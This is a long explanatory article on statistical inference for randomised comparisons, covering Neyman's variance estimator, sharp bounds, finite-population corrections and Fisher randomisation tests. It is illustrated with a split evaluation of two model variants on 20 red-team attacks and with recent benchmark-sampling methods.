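The standard error is the square root of the variance, 16.1 percentage points. The example is small enough to check by going through all 184,756 possible splits. The estimated difference ranges from −20 to +80 points. It lies between 20 and 40 points in about 65% of the splits, and B scores no higher than A in about 6%.

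The minus sign in the formula means that the estimate varies less when the difference between the variants varies more from task to task. The example shows why. Suppose a task moves from B's group to A's. If the attack succeeds on both variants, A's count of successes rises by one and B's falls by one, so A's count minus B's rises by two. If the attack succeeds on neither, this gap doesn't change. If it succeeds on only one, the gap rises by one, whichever variant that is. The average rise across the tasks is 0.9, so the ten attacks that succeed on only one variant are all close to average, and it hardly matters which of them A receives. About 99% of the variance from the random split comes from the other ten attacks, which succeed on both variants or neither.

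### The term that a split evaluation cannot estimate

The developer can estimate $S_A^2$ from the ten attacks that A received, because they are a random sample of the 20, and can estimate $S_B^2$ in the same way. But estimating $S_\tau^2$ would require both models' scores on the same task.

Suppose the table of potential outcomes were different, and the attack succeeded on both variants in 1 task, only on A in 11, only on B in 5 and on neither in 3. The success rates would still be 60% and 30%, and a lottery could still produce 6 successes out of 10 on A and 3 out of 10 on B. But $S_\tau^2$ would be 0.747 instead of 0.432, and the true standard error would be 10.0 points instead of 16.1. A developer who sees only 6 out of 10 and 3 out of 10 can't tell which table produced them.

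Neyman's solution was to leave the last term out and estimate the rest:

$$\hat V = \frac{s_A^2}{n_A} + \frac{s_B^2}{n_B}$$

where $s_A^2$ and $s_B^2$ are the variances of the scores observed in each group. When scores are 0 or 1, each term is $\hat p(1-\hat p)/(n-1)$, with $\hat p$ the observed success rate and *n* the number of tasks in that group. Because $S_\tau^2$ cannot be negative, omitting it can only make the variance too large on average. Statisticians call such an estimator conservative. In the example, $\hat V$ averages 0.0474 over all the lotteries, which corresponds to a standard error of 21.8 points, about a third more than the true 16.1.

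The overestimate disappears only if the difference between the variants is the same on every task. With pass-or-fail scores this almost never happens, because each task's difference must be −1, 0 or +1, so the differences vary whenever their average is any other number. *A Potential Tale of Two by Two Tables from Completely Randomized Experiments* (2015) uses this fact to improve on Neyman's estimator for such scores, and *Sharp bounds on the variance in randomized experiments* (2014) derives the tightest bounds on the variance for scores in general.

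A simulation in *A First Course in Causal Inference* shows how large the overestimate can be. It assigned 60 of 100 units to treatment and changed only how the two fixed sets of potential outcomes were paired within units. The true variance was 0.036 when the treatment effect was the same for every unit, 0.020 when the pairing was random, and 0.007 when high outcomes under treatment were paired with low outcomes under control. The average estimated variance was 0.036 in all three cases, because the estimator uses the two sets separately, regardless of how they are paired. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect 94.7%, 98.9% and 100% of the time, respectively.

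An interval that is too wide is a safe mistake for some claims but not for others. It protects a developer from announcing an improvement too readily. But the textbook warns that conservative inference can be harmful when the outcome is a drug's side effects, because a real harm may go unreported. Similarly, if a red-team comparison is meant to find out whether a new version lets more attacks through, an inflated standard error could make a real weakness look like chance.

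### One estimator for two targets

Now suppose that the 20 attacks are themselves random draws from a wider population, and that the lottery then splits them. A's ten scores are independent draws from the population of scores under A, and B's ten are independent draws from the population of scores under B. They come from different tasks, so the two averages are independent and their variances add:

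$$\text{Var}_{\text{super}}(\hat\tau) = \frac{V_A}{n_A} + \frac{V_B}{n_B}$$

$V_A$ and $V_B$ are the population versions of $S_A^2$ and $S_B^2$. If they equal the values of $S_A^2$ and $S_B^2$ for the 20 attacks, the superpopulation standard error is 21.8 points, the same as Neyman's formula gives without its last term.

Ding, Li and Miratrix (2017), in *Bridging Finite and Super Population Causal Inference*, explain the match with the law of total variance. It divides the variance of an estimate into the average variance once something is held fixed, plus the variance that comes from that thing changing. Here the tasks are held fixed:

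$$\text{Var}_{\text{super}}(\hat\tau) = E\big[\text{Var}(\hat\tau \mid \text{tasks})\big] + \frac{V_\tau}{n}$$

The first term is the variance from randomly splitting tasks between the models, averaged over the sets of tasks that the evaluator might have drawn. The second is the variance from drawing the tasks. Each set has its own true average difference, and these averages vary around the population average with variance $V_\tau/n$, where $V_\tau$ is the effect variation in the population. The term that Neyman had to leave out for a fixed set of tasks is therefore the same size as the uncertainty that an evaluator adds by generalising to new ones.

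The example's total variance of 474 squared percentage points is the sum of 258 from the random split of tasks between models and 216 from the draw of tasks. The square root of 216 is 14.7 percentage points, the superpopulation standard error of the crossed design, in which tasks are not split.

| Design | Fixed-task standard error | Superpopulation standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed: both variants attempt all 20 attacks | 0 | 14.7 points |
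| Split: ten attacks per variant | 16.1 points | 21.8 points |

The law of total variance alone shows only that Neyman's formula is right on average over randomly drawn sets of tasks. Ding and colleagues use an algebraic argument to show that the formula holds for each particular set, including one that wasn't sampled from a larger population. Any error in the formula would have to be a fixed combination of the variances of the two sets of scores and their covariance. The error averages zero for every possible population, whatever the values of those three quantities, so each coefficient in the combination must be zero.

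The two targets have different variances, but the usual estimator is $\hat V$ for both. For the superpopulation target it is unbiased. For the fixed-task target it is too large on average by $S_\tau^2/n$. If the attack succeeds on A in 6 of its 10 tasks and on B in 3 of its 10, $\hat V$ is 0.05 and the standard error is 22.4 points. The usual 95% interval for the difference runs from −14 to 74 points, and the developer can print it as a statement about these 20 attacks or about the wider class they represent. (The figure changes a little with the lottery. The uneven split that gave 8 out of 10 and 3 out of 10 has a standard error of 20.3 points.)

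Bai, Shaikh and Tabord-Meehan (2024), in *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments*, show that in large samples, a 95% interval based on Neyman's variance captures the population average 95% of the time and the average for the fixed units at least 95% of the time. They add that a standard error based on a tighter design-based bound is generally too small for the superpopulation target. An evaluator who uses one to narrow the interval therefore has to give up the claim about other tasks.

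Regression software can produce $\hat V$, but not always by default. If an analyst regresses the scores on an indicator for the variant, the coefficient is the difference in averages, but the default standard error roughly swaps the two group sizes, dividing $s_A^2$ by $n_B$ and $s_B^2$ by $n_A$. This makes no difference with ten tasks in each group, though it can when the group sizes differ. *A First Course in Causal Inference* gives an example from a job-training experiment, where the default standard error is 633 and Neyman's is 671. The HC2 robust option reproduces Neyman's figure exactly.

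Saving runs is also a weak reason to split the tasks. If the developer has only 20 runs and splits the 20 attacks between the variants, the formulas give standard errors of 16.1 points for the fixed-task target and 21.8 for the superpopulation target. If the developer instead picks ten attacks at random and runs both variants on each, the standard errors are 14.7 and 20.8. Running both variants on half the tasks gives smaller standard errors for both targets whenever the variants' scores are positively correlated across tasks. The correlation here is only 0.09, so the gain is small, but it would be much larger for two models that tend to do poorly on the same questions. The developer would also have both scores for each of the ten attacks, and could use them to estimate $S_\tau^2$.

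### When the models answer randomly

So far we have assumed that each variant always responds to a given attack in the same way. Suppose instead that an attack on task *i* succeeds with probability $p_i^A$ under A and $p_i^B$ under B, and that the evaluator runs each task once, on its randomly assigned variant. The fixed-task target is now the average of $p_i^A - p_i^B$ over the tasks.

The law of total variance applies again, this time holding the assignment fixed. Given the assignment, the expected estimate is the difference between the average probabilities in the two groups. Its variance over lotteries is Neyman's formula with probabilities in place of scores. To this we add the variance from the runs themselves. One run of task *i* on A has variance $p_i^A(1-p_i^A)$. Averaging $n_A$ independent runs and then averaging over lotteries gives the mean of $p^A(1-p^A)$ across all the tasks,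 divided by $n_A$. The same holds for B, so the full variance is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\tau) = \frac{S_{p^A}^2 + \overline{p^A(1-p^A)}}{n_A} + \frac{S_{p^B}^2 + \overline{p^B(1-p^B)}}{n_B} - \frac{S_\Delta^2}{n}$$

The bars denote averages over all *n* tasks, $S_{p^A}^2$ and $S_{p^B}^2$ are the variances of the probabilities across tasks, and $S_\Delta^2$ is the variance of $p_i^A - p_i^B$ across tasks.

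An evaluator who uses $\hat V$ doesn't need to add anything for run-to-run variation. The observed scores in A's group vary both because tasks have different success probabilities and because each run involves chance. On average, $s_A^2$ therefore equals the whole numerator of the first term, and $s_B^2$ equals that of the second. $\hat V$ leaves out only $S_\Delta^2/n$, so it is conservative only to the extent that the difference in success probabilities between the models varies from task to task.

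We can make the attack outcomes in the red-team example random without changing the success rates of 60% and 30%. At one extreme, every attack has a 60% chance of succeeding on A and a 30% chance on B. A halfway version moves each probability halfway from its original 0 or 1 to the variant's average, so each attack's probability is 0.8 or 0.3 on A and 0.65 or 0.15 on B. The last column of the table is the square root of the average $\hat V$.

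| How the variants respond | True fixed-task standard error | Standard error from Neyman's estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same way on a given attack | 16.1 points | 21.8 points |
| Halfway | 20.0 points | 21.4 points |
| With the same probability on every attack | 21.2 points | 21.2 points |

The estimated standard error is nearly the same in all three cases, while the true standard error rises across them until it matches the estimate. When the difference in probabilities is the same on every task, generalising to new tasks adds no uncertainty, so the fixed-task and superpopulation standard errors are equal. Wang's comparisons of similar models may be close to that case, because run-to-run variation usually dominated in them.

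More runs reduce the variance from run-to-run randomness but not the variance from randomly assigning tasks to variants. If the evaluator repeats each task many times on its assigned variant, the fixed-task standard error in the halfway version falls from 20.0 points to a floor of 8.0. In a crossed design, it would fall to zero. The estimated standard error would level off at 10.9 points, so the relative overestimate would grow from about 7% to 36%.

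Neyman combined random assignment with random outcomes. *Comments on the Neyman-Fisher Controversy and Its Consequences* (Sabbaghi and Rubin, 2014) reports that his 1935 paper on agricultural experiments described a plot's yield as a fixed mean plus a random "technical error", such as an inaccuracy in measuring the crop. His variance for the difference between two treatments therefore includes an error term for each treatment, divided by the number of plots that received it. He gave every plot the same error variance, whereas the corresponding variance in an evaluation, $p(1-p)$, differs between tasks. Sabbaghi and Rubin call the technical errors "rather obscure" and quote Oscar Kempthorne's 1952 objection that it is artificial to imagine repeating an experiment under the same conditions with only these errors changing. The objection is weaker for a language model, because an evaluator can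 rerun the same prompt on the same model and see the score change.

A more general theory of random potential outcomes appears to remove the need for a conservative estimator. Yang (2025), in *Design-Based Inference under Random Potential Outcomes*, keeps the units fixed but lets their outcomes depend on a hidden random environment, and targets the average effect over all such environments. If the environment is the randomness in a model's responses, this target is again the average of $p_i^A - p_i^B$. Yang argues that the variance can then be estimated consistently, meaning the estimate approaches the true variance as the number of units grows, whereas fixed potential outcomes allow only an upper bound.

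The theory requires each unit's outcome to depend on only a few of the others. If one hidden shock affects every unit, adding units doesn't help us learn how the results would differ under another shock. The formula for random responses above is similarly limited because it treats runs as independent. If a faulty server setting degraded every response on the day of the test, we couldn't detect it by adding tasks or by looking at $\hat V$.

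Yang's result is consistent with the $S_\Delta^2/n$ gap because its variance estimator uses information that a split evaluation lacks. The estimator subtracts each unit's true expected effect from its estimated effect, and Yang assumes that a sharp null hypothesis supplies the true expected effects. In the red-team example, the developer would have to specify $p_i^A - p_i^B$ for each of the 20 attacks. The simulations that check the coverage of Yang's intervals use the true values. A developer who doesn't know them could subtract the overall average difference instead, but then the variation between tasks would stay in the squared deviations and make the variance estimate too large by about $S_\Delta^2/n$, the same excess as in Neyman's estimator.

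## When do the two standard errors come apart under random assignment?

When the developer randomly assigns ten attacks to each variant, the estimated difference has a standard error of 16.1 percentage points for these 20 attacks and 21.8 for the wider class they represent. In Neyman's formula, the two standard errors differ only because of $S_\tau^2$, the variance across tasks of the difference between the variants. The gap can range from zero to the full superpopulation standard error.

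With equal groups, Neyman's formula simplifies to

$$\text{Var}_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{S_{a+b}^2}{n}, \qquad \text{Var}_{\text{super}} = \frac{S_{a+b}^2 + S_{\tau}^2}{n}$$

where $S_{a+b}^2$ is the variance across tasks of the sum of the two potential outcomes. The superpopulation formula assumes, here and below, that scores vary as much in the wider class as among the 20 attacks.

If the scores also vary about equally under A and B, the ratio of the two standard errors depends only on ρ, the correlation between the variants' scores across tasks:

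$$\frac{\text{SE}_{\text{fixed}}}{\text{SE}_{\text{super}}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

The red-team variants have a correlation of 0.09, so the fixed-task standard error is 74% of the superpopulation one. At a correlation of 0.5 it would be 87%, and at 0.9 it would be 97%. The choice between the two standard errors therefore matters most when the models fail on different tasks, and very little when they fail on the same ones.

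### Constant effects and opposite outcomes

The gap between the two standard errors disappears when the difference between the variants is the same on every task. With graded scores, this can happen with an effect of any size. If B lowered every attack's harm rating by exactly two points, $S_\tau^2$ would be zero. With pass-or-fail scores, it happens only if no attack's outcome depends on the variant, or if every attack succeeds on the same variant and fails on the other.

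At the other extreme, every attack succeeds on exactly one variant. Suppose 13 of the 20 attacks succeed only on A and 7 only on B. If the lottery assigns *k* of the 13 to A, then *k* of A's ten attacks succeed. A's other 10 − *k* attacks come from the 7 that succeed only on B, so B gets the remaining *k* − 3 of those 7, which all succeed. The estimated difference is then 3 out of 10, whatever *k* is. Every lottery gives the true difference for these 20 attacks, so the fixed-task standard error is zero.

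| Potential outcomes of the 20 attacks | Fixed-task standard error | Superpopulation standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 9 succeed on both variants, 11 on neither | 22.8 points | 22.8 points |
| The running example | 16.1 points | 21.8 points |
| 13 succeed only on A, 7 only on B | 0 | 21.9 points |

The cancellation is exact only when the groups are the same size. If A received eight of the attacks in the last row and B received twelve, the fixed-task standard error would be 4.5 points.

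In the case shown in the last row, a developer could not know that the estimate was exact. The data might show 7 successes out of 10 on A and 4 out of 10 on B, and Neyman's estimator would then give a standard error of about 22 points.

### What the two success rates reveal

A split evaluation never shows both scores for a task, but the two success rates limit how the scores can be paired. If the attack succeeds on A in 12 of the 20 tasks and on B in 6, there must be at least 6 tasks where it succeeds on A but not on B. The effect is +1 on those tasks but averages 0.30 overall, so it cannot be constant. Seven sets of potential outcomes are consistent with the two rates.

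| Succeeds on both | Only on A | Only on B | On neither | Fixed-task standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 19.1 points |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 17.6 points |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 16.1 points |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 5 | 14.3 points |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 12.4 points |
| 1 | 11 | 5 | 3 | 10.0 points |
| 0 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 6.9 points |

The true standard error therefore lies between 6.9 and 19.1 points, and Neyman's 21.8 is too high. Statisticians call these limits sharp because no narrower range would cover every case consistent with the rates.

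James Robins derived bounds of this kind for yes-or-no outcomes in 1988. *A Potential Tale of Two by Two Tables from Completely Randomized Experiments* gives a simple formula for the smallest effect variation:

$$\frac{S_\tau^2}{n} \ge \frac{|\tau|(1-|\tau|)}{n-1}$$

Here τ is the true average difference. The minimum occurs when no attack's difference has the opposite sign from τ, as in the first row of the table, where the difference is 1 on 30% of the tasks and 0 on the rest. The right-hand side is then 0.3 × 0.7/19, or 0.011. Subtracting it from Neyman's 0.047 leaves 0.036, and taking the square root gives a standard error of 19.1 points. The subtraction reduces the standard error about as much as adding six attacks would.

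The bound is most useful when the two success rates differ by 50 points and is useless when they are equal. Models with equal success rates may have solved the same tasks or quite different ones, so the rates do not rule out a constant effect of zero. The bound is therefore almost no help in separating two closely matched models, even if the true effect variation is large.

Neyman had already proposed a tighter limit that uses only the variances of the two sets of scores and the fact that their correlation can be at most 1 (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). In the example, this limit lowers the standard error only from 21.76 to 21.75 points. It helps so little because it allows a perfect correlation between the variants' scores, which is impossible for pass-or-fail scores with success rates of 60% and 30%.

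*Sharp bounds on the variance in randomized experiments* extends Robins's result to scores of any kind. The method pairs the observed scores in the two groups by rank, lowest with lowest and highest with highest. This gives the largest possible covariance between the two sets of scores, and therefore the largest possible variance of the estimate. Pairing the highest scores in one group with the lowest in the other gives the smallest possible variance.

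The gain in a real trial was modest. Callers asked 1,561 people to donate to a gay rights organisation, and a random half heard an extra sentence that revealed the caller's sexual orientation. *Sharp bounds on the variance in randomized experiments* reports that the sharp upper bound cut the estimated variance by 7%, a reduction that would otherwise have required more than 100 additional people. The 95% interval for the effect on the average donation narrowed from [−\$1.56, \$0.19] to [−\$1.53, \$0.17].

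### Why ten tasks per variant are too few

The 19.1 points come from the true success rates on all 20 attacks, which a split evaluation doesn't reveal. The developer sees ten scores per variant and has to put estimated rates into the formula:

$$\hat V_{\text{sharp}} = \frac{\hat p_A(1-\hat p_A)}{n_A-1} + \frac{\hat p_B(1-\hat p_B)}{n_B-1} - \frac{|\hat\tau|(1-|\hat\tau|)}{n-1}$$

The amount subtracted now depends on the same lottery whose uncertainty the developer is trying to measure.

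| Successes on A and B, out of 10 each | Neyman's standard error | With the estimated sharp bound |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 3 | 22.4 points | 19.7 points |
| 8 and 3 | 20.3 points | 16.7 points |
| 4 and 3 | 22.4 points | 21.3 points |

The lottery that overstates the difference most, at 50 points instead of 30, also has the smallest standard error. Across all 184,756 possible splits, the tightened standard error falls below the true value of 16.1 points about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for Neyman's.

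The risk is greatest when the variants do not differ at all. Suppose 9 of the attacks succeed on both variants and 11 on neither. Then $S_\tau^2$ is zero, and the formula should subtract nothing from Neyman's variance. But random assignment cannot split nine successes equally between the two groups, so the estimated difference is never zero. The formula counts this chance difference as effect variation and always subtracts something. Its average variance corresponds to a standard error of 21.2 points, while the true value is 22.8.

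*A Potential Tale of Two by Two Tables from Completely Randomized Experiments* warns that the adjusted estimator may be too low in small samples. In simulations with 200 units, however, the estimator's intervals were narrower than Neyman's and kept their coverage. A larger sample doesn't always solve the problem. *Sharp bounds on the variance in randomized experiments* simulated the donation trial with all 1,561 people, assuming the extra sentence had no effect on anyone. The donations were very uneven, ranging from nothing to \$150. Intervals based on the sharp bound contained the true effect 93.7% of the time, compared with 95.2% for conventional intervals. When the simulation included a large effect for some people, coverage of the sharp intervals rose to between 95.4% and 96.0%, and the conventional ones were wider than necessary.

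Evaluators can learn more about effect variation if they know relevant attributes of the tasks in advance. If variant B's safeguards mainly help against one family of attacks, evaluators can see the difference between families even in a split evaluation. Abadie and colleagues show that using fixed attributes such as attack family can improve on the conventional variance estimate. *Sharp Bounds on the Variance of General Regression Adjustment in Randomized Experiments* (2024) extends the sharp bounds to estimates that adjust for such attributes. With two families of ten attacks each, however, each family would have only about five scores per variant.

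*A First Course in Causal Inference* notes that researchers rarely use the sharper bounds, partly because ordinary regression software already produces Neyman's estimate. A developer with 20 tasks loses little by using Neyman's estimate too. Even if the developer knew the true success rates, the sharper bound would narrow the interval by only about an eighth, and the narrower interval would apply only to a claim about these 20 tasks.

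### Sampling from a bank of known size

An evaluator may also draw the *n* tasks at random from a real bank of *N* and want a result for the whole bank, as with the bank of 200 attacks in the crossed design.

For one model's average score, the variance is the textbook value multiplied by the share of the bank that the evaluator did not draw:

$$\text{Var}(\bar s) = \frac{S^2}{n}\left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)$$

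The factor in brackets is the finite population correction, and *n*/*N* is the sampling fraction. The correction follows from Neyman's formula. Drawing a sample divides the bank into *n* tasks with known scores and *N* − *n* tasks with unknown ones. This is like randomly assigning the tasks to two treatments with identical effects, so the gap between the two groups' average scores has variance $S^2/n + S^2/(N-n)$. The bank average weights the two groups by size, so the sample average differs from it by the gap multiplied by the undrawn share, (*N* − *n*)/*N*. Multiplying the variance by the square of that share gives the formula above.

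The standard error of variant A's success rate is 11.2 points if the 20 attacks are sampled from an unlimited population, 10.1 points if they come from a bank of 100, and 7.9 points if they come from a bank of 40.

The correction for a split comparison is smaller. Branson and Dasgupta (2018), in *Sampling-based randomized designs for causal inference under the potential outcomes framework*, give the variance as

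$$\text{Var}(\hat\tau) = \frac{S_A^2}{n_A} + \frac{S_B^2}{n_B} - \frac{S_\tau^2}{N}$$

with all three variances taken across the bank. Setting *N* equal to *n* gives Neyman's formula. As *N* grows, the last term vanishes and leaves the superpopulation variance. Bai and colleagues accordingly describe superpopulation inference as an approximation for a sample that makes up a negligible fraction of a finite population.

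The table applies this to the example, assuming that scores vary as much across the bank as among the 20 attacks.

| Size of the bank | Split: ten attacks per variant | Crossed: both variants attempt all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.1 points | 0 |
| 40 | 19.1 points | 10.4 points |
| 100 | 20.7 points | 13.1 points |
| 200 | 21.3 points | 13.9 points |
| 1,000 | 21.7 points | 14.5 points |
| Unlimited | 21.8 points | 14.7 points |

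The bank's size matters less in a split design because the finite-population correction applies only to the variance from drawing the tasks, as Abadie and colleagues show. Random assignment contributes 258 squared points whatever the bank's size, while drawing the tasks contributes 216 × (1 − *n*/*N*). If the developer wants the effect only on the 20 attacks drawn, the bank's size is irrelevant and the standard error is √258, or 16.1 points.

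The developer still can't observe $S_\tau^2$, so the usual estimate remains 21.8 points on average. For a bank of 100 attacks, that is only 5% too high. The sharp bound would lower the estimate by about half a point, which is hardly worth the risk of estimating the bound from ten scores per variant.

Branson and Dasgupta also prove that the order of sampling and random assignment doesn't affect the variance. They were motivated by an experiment in which scientists split a container of nanotubes between two oxidation procedures, then measured only a sample from each half because measuring is slow and expensive. A developer for whom grading is the bottleneck could similarly split all 200 attacks in a bank between A and B, run them, and have people grade ten randomly chosen transcripts from each group. The variance would be the same as if the developer had first drawn 20 attacks and then split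 them.

The finite-population correction can be large when an evaluation uses much of a small pool. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with many variants of each template. Drawing 100 problems from 10 templates instead of 100 produced a measured 3.52-fold increase in the score's standard deviation. A formula with finite-population terms predicted a 3.49-fold increase, while a formula without them predicted 2.77-fold.

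The simpler formula was inaccurate because the comparison draw of 100 templates took much of the pool, including 30 of the 40 templates in one difficulty level. The draw's scores therefore varied less than the formula implies. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks from 12 repositories, leaving out the finite-population terms produced errors of 25% to 35%.

### Two methods that target a finite bank

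Two evaluation methods from 2026 treat a large benchmark as the whole population and sample from it to save money. Neither randomly assigns tasks between models, so their uncertainty comes only from which items the evaluator drew.

The first is Factorized Active Querying (FAQ), which Wu and colleagues use to estimate a model's accuracy on a full list of questions. FAQ uses other models' past results to predict the new model's chance of answering each question correctly. It then draws questions one at a time, favouring those whose answers are hard to predict or would improve the predictions. The estimate starts from the average predicted chance over the full list. For each question drawn, FAQ adds a correction based on the prediction error, with more weight on questions it was unlikely to draw. Because the evaluator sets the drawing probabilities, poor predictions widen the interval but do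 not bias the estimate.

Wu and colleagues tested FAQ on about 2,200 models and two suites totaling about 21,600 questions, using another 2,200 older models as the history. With complete historical data, uniform sampling needed four to five times as many questions to match FAQ's precision, and the best competing method needed 1.8 to 2.4 times as many. Coverage was close to 95%, falling short by less than one percentage point at the smallest budgets. On a new benchmark with no history of its own, uniform sampling needed at most 1.32 times as many questions as FAQ.

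FAQ does not assume that a benchmark's questions are a random sample from a larger population. Wu and colleagues argue that curated benchmarks often contain deliberately hard cases and need not represent what users ask. The interval also treats each answer as fixed, and so excludes run-to-run variation. Its coverage guarantee holds only for large samples, and even the smallest budgets on the two main suites were above 200 questions. A simple interval with a guarantee at any sample size would extend 157 percentage points to either side after 1,200 questions, more than the whole range of possible scores.

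The second method shrinks a benchmark for detecting money laundering. *AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) starts from two test sets, each with more than a million simulated bank transactions, about 0.1% or less of them illicit. It keeps every illicit transaction and every legitimate one that conventional classifiers flag as suspicious, and draws a random sample from the rest. This leaves 3,753 transactions in one set and 2,268 in the other, making them 271 and 611 times smaller.

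Each sampled transaction then represents the similar ones that were left out. The weights matter a great deal because a third of the reduced set is illicit. A model that flagged everything would get an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 50% on the reduced set, but only 0.25% on the full one. After weighting, the seven language models that Nitarach and colleagues tested did about as badly as such a model on the full set.

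The standard errors are design-based and include the factor 1 − *n*/*N* for each group of transactions. The factor is zero for the groups kept in full. In one group, the evaluators drew 713 of about 335,000 transactions, so the factor is 0.998 and makes no practical difference. Nitarach and colleagues report the variation between five runs of each model separately from the sampling error.

Nitarach and colleagues checked the method on conventional classifiers with known full-set scores. They used one family of classifiers to choose the transactions and another to test the estimates. Over 500 draws per configuration, the typical error in F1 was between 0 and 2.6 percentage points, compared with 4.4 to 7.4 for uniform sampling of the legitimate transactions. The 95% intervals were still 27 to 55 points wide. If a classifier flags none of the 713 sampled transactions, the usual variance estimate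 for that group is zero, but the classifier could still be flagging more than a thousand of the 335,000, about as many false alarms as there are illicit transactions in the whole test set. They therefore use a more conservative interval that allows for false alarms the sample missed, and it contained the full-set score in at least 99.6% of draws.

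## What can a Fisher randomisation test show with a handful of tasks?

Neyman's standard error for a split evaluation tends to be too large, and his interval relies on a bell-curve approximation that is rough with ten tasks per variant. Fisher's randomisation test uses neither that standard error nor that approximation. It produces a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a null hypothesis is true. But it tests only the narrow null hypothesis that the choice of variant makes no difference on any task. Statisticians call this the sharp null because it specifies every score that the evaluator did not see.

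### Counting the other lotteries

Suppose attacks succeed in 6 of the 10 tasks assigned to variant A and 3 of the 10 assigned to variant B. Under the sharp null, each attack would have had the same result on the other variant. The evaluator can therefore fill in the missing results, with nine attacks succeeding on both variants and eleven on neither.

With the table complete, the evaluator can work out the difference in success rates that each of the 184,756 possible lotteries would have produced. In 34,166 of them A's rate is at least 30 points higher than B's, and in another 34,166 it is at least 30 points lower. The two-sided p-value is the share of lotteries in either group:

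$$p = \frac{68{,}332}{184{,}756} \approx 0.37$$

If the variants behaved identically, more than a third of the possible random assignments would produce a gap this large. For pass-or-fail scores, this calculation is the same as Fisher's exact test, which most statistical software includes.

The p-value is exact, meaning that if the sharp null is true, p is 0.05 or less in at most 5% of lotteries, and the same holds for any other threshold. This is because the 20 scores are then fixed and the lottery picks each split with equal probability, so it has at most a 5% chance of picking one of the most extreme 5%. The argument doesn't require a population of tasks, normally distributed scores or a minimum sample size, so it applies even to attacks that a developer chose by hand.

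Larger evaluations have too many possible splits to list. There are more than 10²⁹ ways to split 100 tasks evenly, so software draws random splits instead. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference*, adding one to both the count of extreme splits and the number of draws keeps the p-value valid, however few the draws.

### The smallest p-value a small evaluation can produce

The test always counts the observed split, so p can never be zero. When the groups are the same size, it also counts the split that swaps them, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2 divided by the number of possible splits.

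| Tasks per variant | Possible splits | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.00001 |

With six tasks, no result can reach the usual 0.05 threshold, even if the attack succeeds on A every time and never on B. With eight tasks, only a perfect split like this reaches it, with p = 0.03. If the attack also succeeds on one of the four B tasks, p rises to 0.14.

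Fisher's example had eight units, each a cup of tea. A lady said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone in first, and she picked out the four milk-first cups from the eight. Someone guessing would do this once in 70 attempts on average, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.014. With six cups, a perfect score would have given a p-value of 0.05.

Even with 20 tasks, the possible p-values are far apart. When nine attacks succeed in total, the only two-sided p-values a lottery can produce are 1, 0.37, 0.07, 0.005 and 0.0001. A developer who uses the 0.05 threshold would then raise a false alarm in only 0.5% of lotteries, which is safe but wasteful because the threshold allows 5%. Whatever the total number of successes, a gap of 60 percentage points brings p below 0.05. A gap of 50 points does so only when the results are 5 and 0 successes, or 10 and 5.

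So the test has little power here, meaning little chance of detecting a real difference. In the running example, the true difference is 30 points, but p is below 0.05 in only about 6% of the possible lotteries. A developer who gets a large p-value therefore learns almost nothing about whether the two variants behave alike.

### No effect on any task, or no effect on average

Rejecting the sharp null shows that the variant matters on at least one task. A developer usually wants to know about the average difference, and statisticians call the hypothesis that this average is zero the weak or average null. Suppose ten attacks succeed only on A and the other ten only on B. The average difference is zero, but the sharp null is false for every task. The randomisation test could never detect this, because every even split would give A and B equal success rates and a p-value of 1.

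Neyman and Fisher quarrelled over these two hypotheses at the Royal Statistical Society in 1935. Neyman argued that, under the average null, a standard test for agricultural experiments was biased for the Latin square, in which each treatment appears once in every row and column of plots. He said that for a farmer it is "immaterial whether any two varieties react a little differently" to differences in the soil, as long as their yields are equal over a larger field. Fisher replied that Neyman had misunderstood the purpose of the test, but allowed that Neyman's question might be more important.

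Sabbaghi and Rubin rechecked Neyman's algebra and found a crucial mistake in an equation that only Fisher, among the discussants, had identified as wrong. They also show that the quantities Neyman compared do not determine how often the test gives a false positive. Neyman and Fisher never reconciled. Sabbaghi and Rubin think the quarrel harmed statistics because it led researchers to abandon potential outcomes for linear models.

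In 1952, Kempthorne preferred Fisher's sharp null for basic research, where it matters that a treatment acts differently on different plots, and Neyman's average null for practical questions about a particular batch of material. The same division makes sense for AI evaluations. A developer who wants to check whether a supposedly harmless software change altered anything can test the sharp null, while the average null suits a developer choosing which of two safeguards to release.

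### Ding's paradox

Ding (2014), in *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference*, shows that the standard tests often reject the average null without rejecting the sharp null. This is a paradox because if the variant makes no difference on any task, the average difference must be zero, so evidence against the average null should also count against the sharp null. It can happen in the red-team example. The last column of the table gives the p-value found by dividing the estimated difference by Neyman's standard error and comparing the result with the bell curve.

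| Successes on A and B, out of 10 each | Randomisation test (sharp null) | Neyman's method (average null) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 3 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 8 and 3 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

With 8 and 3 successes, a developer using the 0.05 threshold would conclude that the average difference is not zero, but could not rule out that every individual difference is zero.

The two methods disagree partly because they use different variances. Under the sharp null, all 20 scores are one fixed list, so a real gap between the groups counts as ordinary spread. Ding shows that with equal groups, this makes the randomisation test's variance larger than Neyman's estimate by about τ²/*n*, where τ is the true average difference. In the example, this raises the standard error only from 21.8 to 22.8 points. Most of the disagreement in the middle row comes from the small sample. With the larger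 variance, the bell curve gives a p-value of 0.03, and the exact count raises it to 0.07.

Ding's simulations use larger samples. With 100 units split evenly, Neyman's method rejected its null in 512 of 1,000 random assignments and the randomisation test rejected its own in 497. The randomisation test never rejected when Neyman's method did not. With a 70–30 split and more variable scores in the larger group, Neyman's method rejected 70 times and the randomisation test 8 times. Ding also analysed 32 flights of paper helicopters, which students had built in 16 versions. Neyman's method found 7 of the 15 possible effects significant at the 0.05 level, while the randomisation test found 2.

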